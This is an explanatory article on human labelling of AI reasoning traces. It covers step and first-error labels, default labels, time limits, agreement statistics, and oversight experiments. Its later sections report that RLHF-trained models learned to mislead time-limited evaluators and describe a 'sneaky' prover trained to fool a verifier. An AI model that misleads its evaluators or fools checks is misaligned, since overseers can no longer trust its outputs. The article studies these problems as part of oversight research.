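# Time limits, fatigue and default labels in human annotation of AI reasoning traces

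## What annotators of reasoning traces are asked to do, and what a default label is

A reasoning trace is the text in which an AI model works towards its answer, usually one step at a time. Researchers and AI companies ask annotators to read these traces and judge whether a solution is sound, which step is the first wrong one, or whether a stated reason actually contributed to the answer. The recorded judgements are called labels. Developers train models on them and test other models against them, so one careless label can affect both the trained models and the test results.

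Annotators often work under conditions that make carelessness likely. They may have a time budget, meaning the time a project allows or advises for each item. They may be three hours into a session, or the form may contain an answer before they start reading. Much of the best evidence about these conditions comes from other kinds of annotation, and applying it to reasoning traces requires some care because judging a trace is an unusual task.

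### One solution, labelled three ways

Take a small problem. A baker has 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 rolls, and then bakes 8 more. How many rolls does the baker have now? The answer is 24. Suppose a model writes this:

1. Three trays of 12 rolls make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
2. Selling 20 leaves 36 − 20 = 14 rolls.
3. Baking 8 more gives 14 + 8 = 22 rolls.
4. The answer is 22.

Step 2 contains the mistake, since 36 − 20 is 16.

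A whole-solution verdict on this trace is "incorrect", but such a verdict can refer to the final answer or to the whole argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition-level mathematics, counts a response as correct only if every step is correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), annotators of physics solutions judge the final answer and the reasoning as independent questions, so a trace can be marked as having a right answer and a faulty argument.

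With step labels, annotators judge every step. Step 1 is correct and step 2 is incorrect. Step 3 adds correctly but starts from a wrong number. Under the rules of Pandit and colleagues, any step that rests on an earlier mistake is incorrect, so steps 3 and 4 both fail. If annotators judged each step on its own merits, step 3 would pass, and they could disagree about step 4, which follows from step 3 but is false. Some projects also allow a third label. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), which introduced the large PRM800K dataset, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues let annotators choose "neutral" for ambiguous steps. The question annotators answer can also vary. In *GRACE* (2026), they judge whether each step is faithful to a source text.

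The first-error label is the number of the earliest wrong step, or "none". In the baker example it is 2, which avoids the disagreement over step 3. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the label for a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁ as an index i from the set {−1, 0, …, n−1}, where −1 means that every step is correct. *ProcessBench* counts steps from zero, so the label in the baker example would be 1. It labels only the first error because the correctness of later steps is debatable.

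The "first" mistake is the earliest one, which may not be the most harmful. In an example Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, step 2 of a solution puts a falling body at height 2R when the problem states R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. The label is 2 because that mistake comes earlier. They chose this rule so that annotators would not also have to judge which mistake did the most harm, which is a less reliable judgement.

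A complete set of step labels determines the other two kinds of label. The first-error label is the lowest-numbered incorrect step, and the argument is sound if no step is incorrect. However, an overall verdict of "incorrect" does not show where the error is, and a first-error label of "2" gives no information about steps 3 and 4 without a convention for labelling later steps.

### What the labels are for

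One use of step labels is to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained one to predict, after every step, whether the steps so far were correct (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to score the whole solution. If such a model gave the baker's four steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 of being correct, the solution would score about 0.08. A developer can then generate many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score.

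Training raises the probability of whichever label was recorded. If a hurried annotator left "correct" on step 2, the model becomes slightly more likely to accept 36 − 20 = 14.

Human labels also serve as the reference standard for automatic judges, which are models that check other models' reasoning. A reference standard is the set of labels that a project treats as true when it scores annotators or models. ProcessBench scores judges on finding the first error, while Hard2Verify scores them on step labels, whole-response verdicts and first errors. If a reference label is wrong, a judge that labels that step correctly is marked wrong.

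The third use is oversight of AI systems. Some researchers propose that one model should monitor another's reasoning and flag problems. A monitor that checks only conclusions will miss cases where the output looks acceptable but the process behind it was not. To test whether a monitor checks the reasoning itself, researchers need traces in which someone has already located the fault. Yeadon and colleagues use ordinary physics mistakes for this purpose. They describe the parallel with sabotage as structural and do not present their traces as examples of malicious behaviour.

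### Why the work is slow

The baker's trace takes half a minute to check. Other traces are much longer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, includes wrong solutions of up to 179 steps. Any step may depend on any earlier one, so the annotator has to remember the argument while reading on. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) gives a typical annotation time of 30 to 40 minutes for agent traces, which record the many actions an AI system takes to complete a task.

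Annotators need to know the subject as well as read closely. When a proof invokes a theorem, annotators working for Pandit and colleagues must verify that all the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solution states its consequence correctly. When a model writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they must work out whether it does. Grading a response took 90 minutes on average. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and found that even they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which reduced both speed and quality, so the team gave them reference solutions.

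Annotators can't reliably judge the steps of a trace by its final answer, because faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer, and those are the cases where the labels matter most. If the baker's step 3 had read 14 + 8 = 24, two errors would have cancelled out and the answer would have been right. Real cases are subtler. One physics question in the collection of Yeadon and colleagues was whether the last of three listed quantities, a resonance frequency, goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" on the grounds that an amplitude decreases. That was the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency as well. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent traces, show a run that ends with the right name even though one of its workers, asked whether the man was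 an actor, reasoned "software engineer" and then replied "yes".

### Where default labels come from

An annotator can skip an hour of reading in one second by pressing "next", so it matters what the project records when they do. A default label is the label an item gets if the annotator makes no active judgement. These labels have five main sources, which call for different remedies.

A default label can be a preselected option. For example, if the form opens with "correct" already ticked beside step 2, an annotator who moves on without changing it submits "correct". In Label Studio, an annotation program, project designers can preselect an option with the "selected" parameter, according to the documentation page *Choice*.

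A default label can come from a fallback rule in the instructions. For example, guidelines may tell annotators to mark a step incorrect when they cannot tell whether it is right. The annotator still enters the label, and may have read the step carefully, but the rule determines which label it is. Such rules can favour either label. The guidelines in *PHANTOM RECALL* include "When uncertain, err on the side of marking an error". In Huang and colleagues' example of a labelling scheme drafted by a model, the rule is to "pick No only if you can see a clear mistake", which favours accepting doubtful steps. Designers usually intend fallback rules for difficult steps, but annotators who are short of time may also apply them to steps they have not checked.

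Pandit and colleagues use a similar-looking rule for a different problem. If a proof as a whole overlooks a case, no step obviously contains the error, so annotators mark the last step. They have found a real error, and only its location is set by convention.

Some annotation software fills in several labels from one click. If the annotator marks step 2 of a four-step trace as the first error, the program labels step 1 correct and steps 3 and 4 incorrect, so one judgement produces four labels. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for another annotation tool, Potato, describes this as the standard mode. Uesato and colleagues used the same convention to build their training labels from each annotator's choice of the first major mistake. The "correct" label on step 1 is only as reliable as the annotator's attention before reaching step 2, and the annotator may not have read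 step 4 at all.

A default label can be a model's suggestion, such as "first error: step 3", which the annotator accepts with a click. The suggestion may also come from an earlier annotator. Label Studio has a project setting that copies a model's predictions into every new annotation, where they remain unless the annotator changes them. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a GPT model names the first wrong step, and a human inspector reads that step and looks for errors before it. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two models label every trace. People review only a random sample of 200 traces from those on which the models agree completely, and the rest of those traces keep the models' labels.

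Strictly speaking, a suggested label is a default only if it is recorded when the annotator does nothing. A suggestion shown next to an empty field can sway an annotator, who must still enter a label. Most labels are stored without a record of whether a person or a model gave them, but Annotrace keeps this record for each answer, so later users can separate the two.

A **tie-break rule applied after annotation** can also decide the final label. For example, if two annotators disagree about step 2 and the project marks every disagreement "incorrect", the label comes from the rule even though both annotators judged the step. Projects can choose different rules. Uesato and colleagues report their error rates as a range, where one end counts an error if either of two raters flags it and the other counts it only if both do. Other rules use more information. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity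 of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), which concerns emotions and not reasoning traces, settles ties in favour of the rating with the highest average confidence.

Adjudication, which settles a disagreement by a further judgement, is not a default in this sense. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes one form, "manual tie breaking", in which a person inspects the items that lack a majority and decides them.

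### Missing labels

The alternative to all five is a missing label, which records that nobody made a judgement and is stored separately from real labels. A default is stored as an ordinary "correct" or "incorrect", so it is indistinguishable in training from a considered label. Users of the data can see where a label is missing, and can drop that step or send it to somebody else.

Whether skipped steps remain identifiable can depend on how the file format records them. When annotators can choose only correct or incorrect, Potato stores an unmarked step as 0. If the project adds a neutral option, 0 means "neutral" and an unmarked step is stored as "null". Anyone who merged files from the two settings without noticing this difference would turn the skipped steps from the first setting into neutral ones.

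*ARBOR* (2026), a study of failures in long reasoning traces, lets annotators answer "undecided". This is a real label because an annotator looked at the step and could not settle the question, whereas "neutral" is a finding about the step itself.

Projects can also discard an item when annotators disagree, instead of forcing a decision. Zheng and colleagues start with three annotators per solution, add up to two more until three agree, and discard the solution if three never do. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, keeps only annotations with a majority. Discarding avoids inventing a label, though it probably removes many of the traces that people find hardest to judge. Majority voting gives no answer when three annotators name three different steps, which happened for some coding-agent traces in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026).

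### Four ways of counting mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the annotator flags. Specificity is the share of sound items that the annotator leaves unflagged. If 20 of 100 steps are wrong, an annotator who flags 15 of those and 4 of the 80 sound steps has a sensitivity of 15/20, or 0.75, and a specificity of 76/80, or 0.95.

Now suppose another annotator reads nothing and submits a preselected "correct" every time. Specificity is a perfect 1 and sensitivity is 0, yet this annotator matches the reference standard on 80 steps out of 100. If the preselected option were "incorrect", the two rates would swap and the match would fall to 20. Overall accuracy therefore says little about a default unless one also knows how common errors are. (Readers of Hard2Verify should note that it treats correct steps as the "positives", so its true positive rate corresponds to specificity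 here.)

When asked for a first-error label, an annotator can notice that a trace contains an error without locating it correctly. For example, an annotator who answers "3" for the baker trace is right that it contains an error but has picked the wrong step.

All these rates require a reference standard. Without one, projects can only measure how much annotators agree, often with statistics such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha that correct for chance agreement.

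Two further terms apply when annotators see a suggested label. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong suggestion, and overcorrection is rejecting a right one. The baker's first error is in step 2, so an annotator who accepts a suggestion of step 3 undercorrects, and one who changes a suggestion of step 2 to step 3 overcorrects. Changing a wrong "3" to a wrong "4" is neither, so a project that counts only these two mistakes will miss some bad labels.

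## How unfinished judgements and defaults distort labels and agreement: a model

Most annotators fall between a careful reader and one who submits preselected labels without reading. They judge some steps and run out of time on others, which keep the default label. A small model shows how this affects the labels and why agreement between annotators may not reveal the distortion. The model is illustrative, and its round numbers don't come from a real project.

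### What running out of time does to the labels

Suppose an annotator finishes judging a step with probability f, which rises with the time available. If they finish, they flag an incorrect step with probability s and leave a correct step unflagged with probability c. So s and c are the sensitivity and specificity the annotator would have with unlimited time. If they don't finish, the step gets the default label.

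If the default is "correct", the annotator catches an error only by finishing the step and noticing what is wrong. They wrongly flag a sound step only if they finish it and make a mistake. So:

sensitivity = f·s

specificity = 1 − f(1 − c)

If 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, an annotator who finishes every judgement finds 90 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound steps. That gives 90 + 855 = 945 correct labels, an accuracy of 0.945.

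If a shorter time budget reduces f to 0.6, sensitivity falls to 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 and specificity rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.97. The annotator then gives 54 + 873 = 927 correct labels. Accuracy drops only from 0.945 to 0.927, but the annotator misses 46 errors instead of 10.

With these values of s and c, the default is almost as accurate as the annotator when 90% of the steps are sound, and more accurate when fewer than about 5.3% of steps are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, an annotator who read every step in full would get about 947 labels right, while submitting "correct" for every step would get 950 right.

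Spot checks can also miss the problem if they cover only flagged steps. Two-thirds of the annotator's flags are right both with full reading (90 of 135) and after the cut in time (54 of 81). Among steps labelled "correct", however, the share that contain an error rises from 1.2% (10 of 865) to 5.0% (46 of 919).

With "incorrect" as the default, the formulas mirror the first pair:

sensitivity = 1 − f(1 − s) = 0.94

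specificity = f·c = 0.57

The project now catches nearly every error, but it also marks 387 sound steps as wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.607.

Some forms have no default and demand an answer, so an annotator who runs out of time has to guess. If they guess "incorrect" with probability g, then:

sensitivity = f·s + (1 − f)g

specificity = f·c + (1 − f)(1 − g)

Setting g to 0 or 1 gives back the two defaults.

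| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes every step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| Finishes 60%, default "correct" | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.927 |
| Finishes 60%, default "incorrect" | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.607 |
| Finishes 60%, guesses by coin flip | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.767 |
| Finishes 60%, guesses "incorrect" one time in ten | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.895 |

The accuracies differ widely, but sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0.51 for every annotator who finishes 60% of the steps. In general, this quantity equals f(s + c − 1). It is 0 for an annotator whose labels are unrelated to the steps and 0.85 for the one who finishes every step. Using a fixed default or a blind guess therefore only changes the balance between missed errors and false flags. Recovering the lost information requires more time for the annotator or a default that depends on the step, such as a model's suggestion.

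How much extra time helps depends on how f grows with the time budget. Suppose an annotator who has not yet finished judging a step is equally likely to finish in each additional minute. If a budget leaves 40% of steps unfinished, doubling it leaves 16% unfinished (40% of 40%). Sensitivity then rises from 0.54 to 0.76, and tripling the original budget raises it to 0.84. Real reading times may follow a different curve.

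### Four measures of agreement

Projects that lack a reference standard have to rely on agreement between annotators. The simplest measure is raw agreement, Aₒ, the share of items that two annotators label the same way.

Raw agreement is high whenever one label is common. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

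**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. If Aₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. To find Aₑ, multiply the two annotators' frequencies for each label and add up the products:

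Aₑ = Σₖ p₁(k) · p₂(k)

where p₁(k) is the share of items to which the first annotator gives label k, and p₂(k) is the second annotator's share.

**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to m annotators. If nᵢₖ of them give item i the label k, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of annotators who agree:

agreement on item i = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / m(m − 1)

When two annotators label a step "correct" and a third labels it "incorrect", one of the three pairs agrees, so the step's agreement is 1/3. Aₒ is the average of these values over all items. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, so Aₑ = Σₖ p(k)², where p(k) is the overall share of label k. The final formula is the same as Cohen's.

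Pooling changes kappa only if the annotators use the labels at different rates, and even then the change is usually small. If one annotator in the example finishes everything and the other, working with the default "correct", finishes 60%, Cohen's kappa is 0.402 and the pooled version is 0.397.

**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For two annotators and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to:

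α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁)

where d is the number of items on which they disagree, n is the total number of labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the totals for each label. In his worked case, two observers judge ten items and disagree on four. They use one label 14 times and the other 6 times, so α = 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6) = 0.095. They agree on six items out of ten, which is barely better than chance.

With complete data and unordered labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal. Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. This could suit first-error labels, since answering "3" instead of "2" might count as a smaller disagreement than answering "9". Artstein and Poesio warn that different weightings give different alphas for the same data.

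Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing. It uses every item with at least two labels, while Fleiss' kappa requires the project to drop any item that is missing a label. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted labels at random from simulated data. Alpha stayed accurate even with half the labels missing, at which point Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios they tried. But an annotator who runs out of time on difficult steps does not leave gaps at random, so alpha may not be as accurate in that case.

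### Kappa when two annotators run out of time

Two annotators now label the 1,000 steps, with the same s and c and the default "correct". We assume that their mistakes are independent on steps they both finish. Kappa then depends on whether they run out of time on the same steps.

If the unfinished steps are unrelated, both annotators finish 36% of the steps, only one finishes 48%, and neither finishes 16%. If both annotators leave the same steps unfinished, they both finish the same 60% and leave the other 40% to the default. The table shows the calculation. Fractions of a step are averages over many repetitions.

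| Line of working | Both finish everything | Unfinished steps unrelated | Unfinished steps the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps both flag | 100 × 0.90² = 81 | 100 × 0.54² = 29.16 | 0.6 × 81 = 48.6 |
| Wrong steps neither flags | 100 × 0.10² = 1 | 100 × 0.46² = 21.16 | 0.6 × 1 + 40 = 40.6 |
| Sound steps both flag | 900 × 0.05² = 2.25 | 900 × 0.03² = 0.81 | 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35 |
| Sound steps neither flags | 900 × 0.95² = 812.25 | 900 × 0.97² = 846.81 | 0.6 × 812.25 + 360 = 847.35 |
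| Steps on which they agree | 896.5 | 897.94 | 937.9 |
| Raw agreement Aₒ | 0.8965 | 0.8979 | 0.9379 |
| Steps each annotator flags | 90 + 45 = 135 | 54 + 27 = 81 | 54 + 27 = 81 |
| Chance agreement Aₑ | 0.135² + 0.865² = 0.7665 | 0.081² + 0.919² = 0.8511 | 0.081² + 0.919² = 0.8511 |
| Aₒ − Aₑ | 0.1300 | 0.0468 | 0.0868 |
| 1 − Aₑ | 0.2335 | 0.1489 | 0.1489 |
| κ | **0.56** | **0.31** | **0.58** |

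When the unfinished steps are unrelated, kappa falls from 0.56 to 0.31, which is a useful warning. Raw agreement rises very slightly, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

When both annotators leave the same steps unfinished, kappa rises a little, to 0.58. A project manager who compared this with the 0.56 from an unhurried pilot would conclude that the shorter time budget had done no harm. Yet each annotator misses 46 errors, and only 5.4 of these show up as disagreements, because the other annotator also misses the remaining 40.6.

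This also limits what adjudication can achieve. Even an infallible expert who settles every disagreement would never see a step that both annotators left as "correct". With such an expert, the final labels catch 99 of the 100 errors if both annotators finished everything, 79 if their unfinished steps were unrelated, and 59 if they left the same steps unfinished.

Real annotators probably fall between the two extremes, but there are good reasons to expect a large overlap. People usually read a trace from the top, so if a timer stops them all after ten minutes, nobody reads the last steps. A step that takes one person a long time to check is also likely to take others a long time.

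### Why rare errors make kappa hard to read

Kappa barely changes when both annotators skip 40% of the work. An approximation from Artstein and Poesio explains why. When one label is rare and two annotators use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gives, minus a small correction.

In the example the rare label is "incorrect". With full reading, each annotator flags 135 steps, and the other also flags 83.25 of them (62%). When they skip the same steps, each flags 81, and the other also flags 49.95 of them (again 62%). Skipping removes shared and unshared flags in equal proportion, so only the correction changes. It falls from 0.06 to 0.03, which accounts for the small rise in kappa. So kappa measures how well annotators agree about the errors that at least one of them flagged, and errors that nobody flagged hardly affect it.

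Kappa also changes with the frequency of errors, even if the annotators do not. For two independent annotators with the same sensitivity and specificity:

κ = p(1 − p)(s + c − 1)² / q(1 − q)

where p is the share of steps that are wrong and q is the share that each annotator flags. For the two annotators who finish everything, kappa is 0.72 if half the steps are wrong, 0.56 if 10% are, and 0.23 if 2% are. They find 90% of the errors in all three cases. A low kappa on a set of mostly sound traces is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and Zapf and colleagues caution against judging kappa by fixed cut-offs for this reason.

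Statisticians disagree about what to do. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. On whether the trials had randomised individuals or communities, raw agreement was 0.842 but kappa was only 0.042. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but, for two labels, estimates chance agreement as Aₑ = 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of one label. This estimate can never exceed 0.5, so AC1 remains high when one label dominates. On the same question, AC1 was 0.881.

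Artstein and Poesio accept that kappa can be low when most labels are right, but they think the low value is justified. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and people who label indiscriminately will also often agree if one category is very common.

Where annotators may have left a default label in place, Artstein and Poesio have the better argument. In the example, AC1 rises when annotators leave steps unfinished, from 0.86 when both finish everything to 0.88 when their unfinished steps are unrelated and 0.93 when they are the same. If both read nothing and submitted "correct" 1,000 times, AC1 would be a perfect 1, while kappa would be undefined (0/0).

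Zec and colleagues' own data include a similar case, in which agreement on the trials' designs was 0.781 by AC1 but 0.230 by kappa. They explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish rarer designs from the common parallel one. The high AC1 therefore overstated how reliably the evaluators could make this distinction.

PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, has the same weakness. With two labels it equals 2Aₒ − 1, where Aₒ is raw agreement, so it adds no information. The expert review of reasoning traces in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) had a raw agreement of 92.6% and a mean PABAK of 0.853, close to the 0.852 that the formula gives. Readers can't tell from either number whether annotators agree about errors or only about sound steps.

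### How a shared default passes for agreement

Chance correction assumes that annotators work independently. If two people who can't see each other's answers both flag step 7, the most likely explanation is something in step 7. But if the form had already filled in that label and both people submitted it, the form is an equally good explanation. Kappa is calculated the same way in both cases. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's rule that annotators must work independently for their agreement to show that others could reproduce the labels. They also point out that good agreement can't guarantee correct labels, since two observers may share a prejudice.

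The effect is larger when the default is "incorrect". If both annotators again run out of time on the same 40% of steps, they still agree on 937.9 steps, but each now flags 481, which lowers chance agreement to 0.481² + 0.519² = 0.5007. Kappa becomes (0.9379 − 0.5007)/(1 − 0.5007) = 0.88. Artstein and Poesio describe a common convention that values above 0.8 indicate good reliability. These annotators would meet that standard, although nearly 40% of their labels are wrong.

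A model's suggestion can have a similar effect. Suppose it flags 70% of errors, leaves 95% of sound steps alone, and becomes the label wherever the annotators run out of time. Each annotator's sensitivity is then 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.82, well above the 0.54 they had with a fixed default of "correct" but below the 0.90 they would reach with enough time. Each flags 127 steps, so chance agreement is 0.127² + 0.873² = 0.7783 and kappa is (0.9379 − 0.7783)/(1 − 0.7783) = 0.72. Kappa is higher than the 0.56 for full, unaided reading, even though the labels are worse.

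Evidence from other kinds of annotation fits this pattern. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) warn that annotators who edit the same machine output may agree spuriously. They cite an early part-of-speech tagging project in which agreement was 92.8% when annotators started from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. Some of that gain may have been real, because a program can prevent careless slips, but these figures don't show how much.

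The gain was larger in a more subjective task. When Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label themes in community conversations, full agreement among five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted a model's suggested labels. The researchers conclude that giving everyone the same suggestions inherently raises measures of reliability. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, caution that studies may overestimate the quality of suggested labels if they judge it by agreement. They also cite earlier work in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time, so short time limits and shared suggestions may reinforce each other.

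Language models can show the same pattern when they label data. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelled Bengali social media posts. They agreed most on common fallback labels, such as "no" for sarcasm or hatefulness, while their agreement on rare labels was close to chance.

Adding annotators does not solve the problem if they all run out of time on the same steps. When five such annotators leave a step as "correct" under the original default, the chance that they missed an error is 4.9%, barely lower than the 5.0% after a single annotator. Someone who knew that each has a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.97, but assumed independence, would put the chance at 0.3%. Majority voting can't help either, because no number of annotators will find an error in the 40% of steps that nobody finishes.

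Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when annotators share a persistent bias, methods that assume independent judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also identify conditions under which asking more people to inspect the existing label can't distinguish a right label from a shared mistake, and conditions under which obtaining a new label can.

In the model, storing unfinished steps as missing labels removes the false agreement. Kappa is then calculated only from steps that both annotators finished, and it returns to 0.56 whether or not they left the same steps unfinished.

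### The least safe assumptions

The model assumes that f is the same for every step, which is probably false. If the annotator still finishes 600 steps, but only 40 of the 100 wrong ones because errors tend to occur in difficult passages, then with the default "correct", sensitivity drops to 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36, while accuracy is still 0.908. Wrong steps may instead be quicker to judge, since most people can spot a slip like 36 − 20 = 14 in seconds, whereas confirming that a sound proof step covers every case may take minutes. If the annotator finishes 80 of the wrong steps and 520 of the sound ones, sensitivity is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.946, slightly higher than with full reading.

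The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently is also doubtful. Both annotators are likely to miss a subtle error, and Yang and colleagues cite studies in which annotators' reliability varied substantially from item to item. Shared mistakes inflate agreement even when nobody runs out of time. If both unhurried annotators missed the same 10 errors, instead of having only 1 missed error in common, kappa would be 0.63 rather than 0.56.

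The model also treats steps separately. But if steps 3 and 4 carry over the baker's error from step 2, an annotator who misses that error would probably mislabel them as well.

The model's weakest assumption may be that annotators either finish a step or learn nothing from it. Someone halfway through a step may already suspect a mistake and change the default, so the model would overestimate the loss. Others may respond to a deadline by skimming everything, so that f stays at 1 while s falls. An annotator who skims every step with a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.97 has the same error rates as one who judges 60% of the steps carefully and leaves the rest as "correct". Either annotator would flag 8.1% of steps when 10% are wrong, and estimating the true share from the flags requires knowing both error rates. Missing labels or a record of the time spent on each step could help distinguish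 the two annotators.

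## Experiments in which people judge model reasoning against the clock

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied whether training a model to get right answers makes its reasoning harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to judge each model-written solution to a grade-school maths problem. They varied the model that wrote the solution but kept the time limit the same.

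### The 45-second study

The starting model was from the GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on mathematical text, including derivations written by people. The researchers trained one version of it with a reward only for correct final answers and took solutions from two points in that training.

The researchers trained another version of the model to write checkable solutions. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, predicts whether they are correct. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but these must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The researchers retrain the verifier on both kinds in each round, so it becomes harder to fool. The main human experiment used only the helpful solutions, since the sneaky ones had appeared in an earlier pilot with design flaws.

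For each problem and each version of the model, the team took up to one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, they dropped about a third of the problems because a version had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions. They then assigned the solutions to contractors at random, while making sure each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each version.

Contractors had to judge the whole solution, not only its final answer, without a calculator or scratch paper. They clicked "True" or "False", and anyone who ran out of time was told to "make your best guess based on what you have read so far". OpenAI paid them for completing the work and never told them whether they were right. Nobody worked for more than four hours. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers reported 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

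Contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions written by the starting model. They were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the model trained only for right answers, especially on problems that model often got wrong. Kirchner and colleagues plot these accuracies and times without stating the values. OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions.

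Over successive rounds of checkability training, contractors judged the model's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the trained model solved many more problems. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, and according to OpenAI it achieved half of that model's improvement.

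Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by training one model to get right answers and a separate "translator" model to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that less capable systems can check.

### What a single limit leaves open

The experiment measures how readable solutions are under a 45-second limit. It can't measure how much the limit raises the error rate, because the published result is consistent with both a large effect and none. Suppose contractors misjudged 15% of the starting model's solutions and 30% of the highly optimised ones (invented figures that match OpenAI's ratio). If they would have misjudged 5% of each with unlimited time, the limit raised the error rate by 10 percentage points on the first set and 25 on the second. If they would have misjudged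 15% and 30% anyway, the limit had no effect on the error rate.

Solution length makes this result harder to interpret. The model trained only for correct answers began solving each problem in several ways, so its solutions grew longer before they became largely unintelligible. Under a fixed time limit, people have less time to judge each line of a longer solution.

The model in the previous section gives an idea of how much this could matter. When half the solutions are wrong and annotators guess blindly on those they don't finish:

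accuracy = 1/2 + f(s + c − 1)/2

With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, contractors who finish every solution make errors on 7.5% of them. If they finish only 82%, the error rate rises to 15%. So the errors could double even if contractors judged the solutions they finished as well as before. The late solutions were also confusing, and both causes probably contributed. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of the length of model responses and people's ability to find errors in them, has the same difficulty separating the causes, because the researchers didn't vary length independently of reading time. They recommend that future studies limit or log the time.

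Several smaller choices also affect the comparison:

- Excluding contractors at chance level is reasonable if they weren't trying, but some people may have been guessing because 45 seconds was too short for them. Removing them would hide part of the limit's cost.
- The plotted times cover only solutions that contractors labelled correctly, and no time could exceed 45 seconds, so they probably understate how much longer the difficult solutions would take to check.
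- Dropping the one-sided problems left those on which the model sometimes failed. Human accuracy fell most on problems of that kind, so the increase in errors across all problems may be smaller.
- The paper defines a correct solution by its final answer, while contractors judged the whole argument. A contractor who rejected a right answer because of a faulty step may therefore have counted as wrong.

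### A few minutes per item

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set time limits on two evaluation tasks. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could read the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. Another ten evaluators, students with Python experience, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The arguments resemble reasoning traces more closely than the programs do.

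Like Kirchner and colleagues, the team compared outputs from before and after a stage of training, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. After RLHF, the evaluators' error rate on the reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one version of the reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programs it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They also accepted wrong outputs 18 to 24 percentage points more often.

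Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the increase. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of a possible 600.

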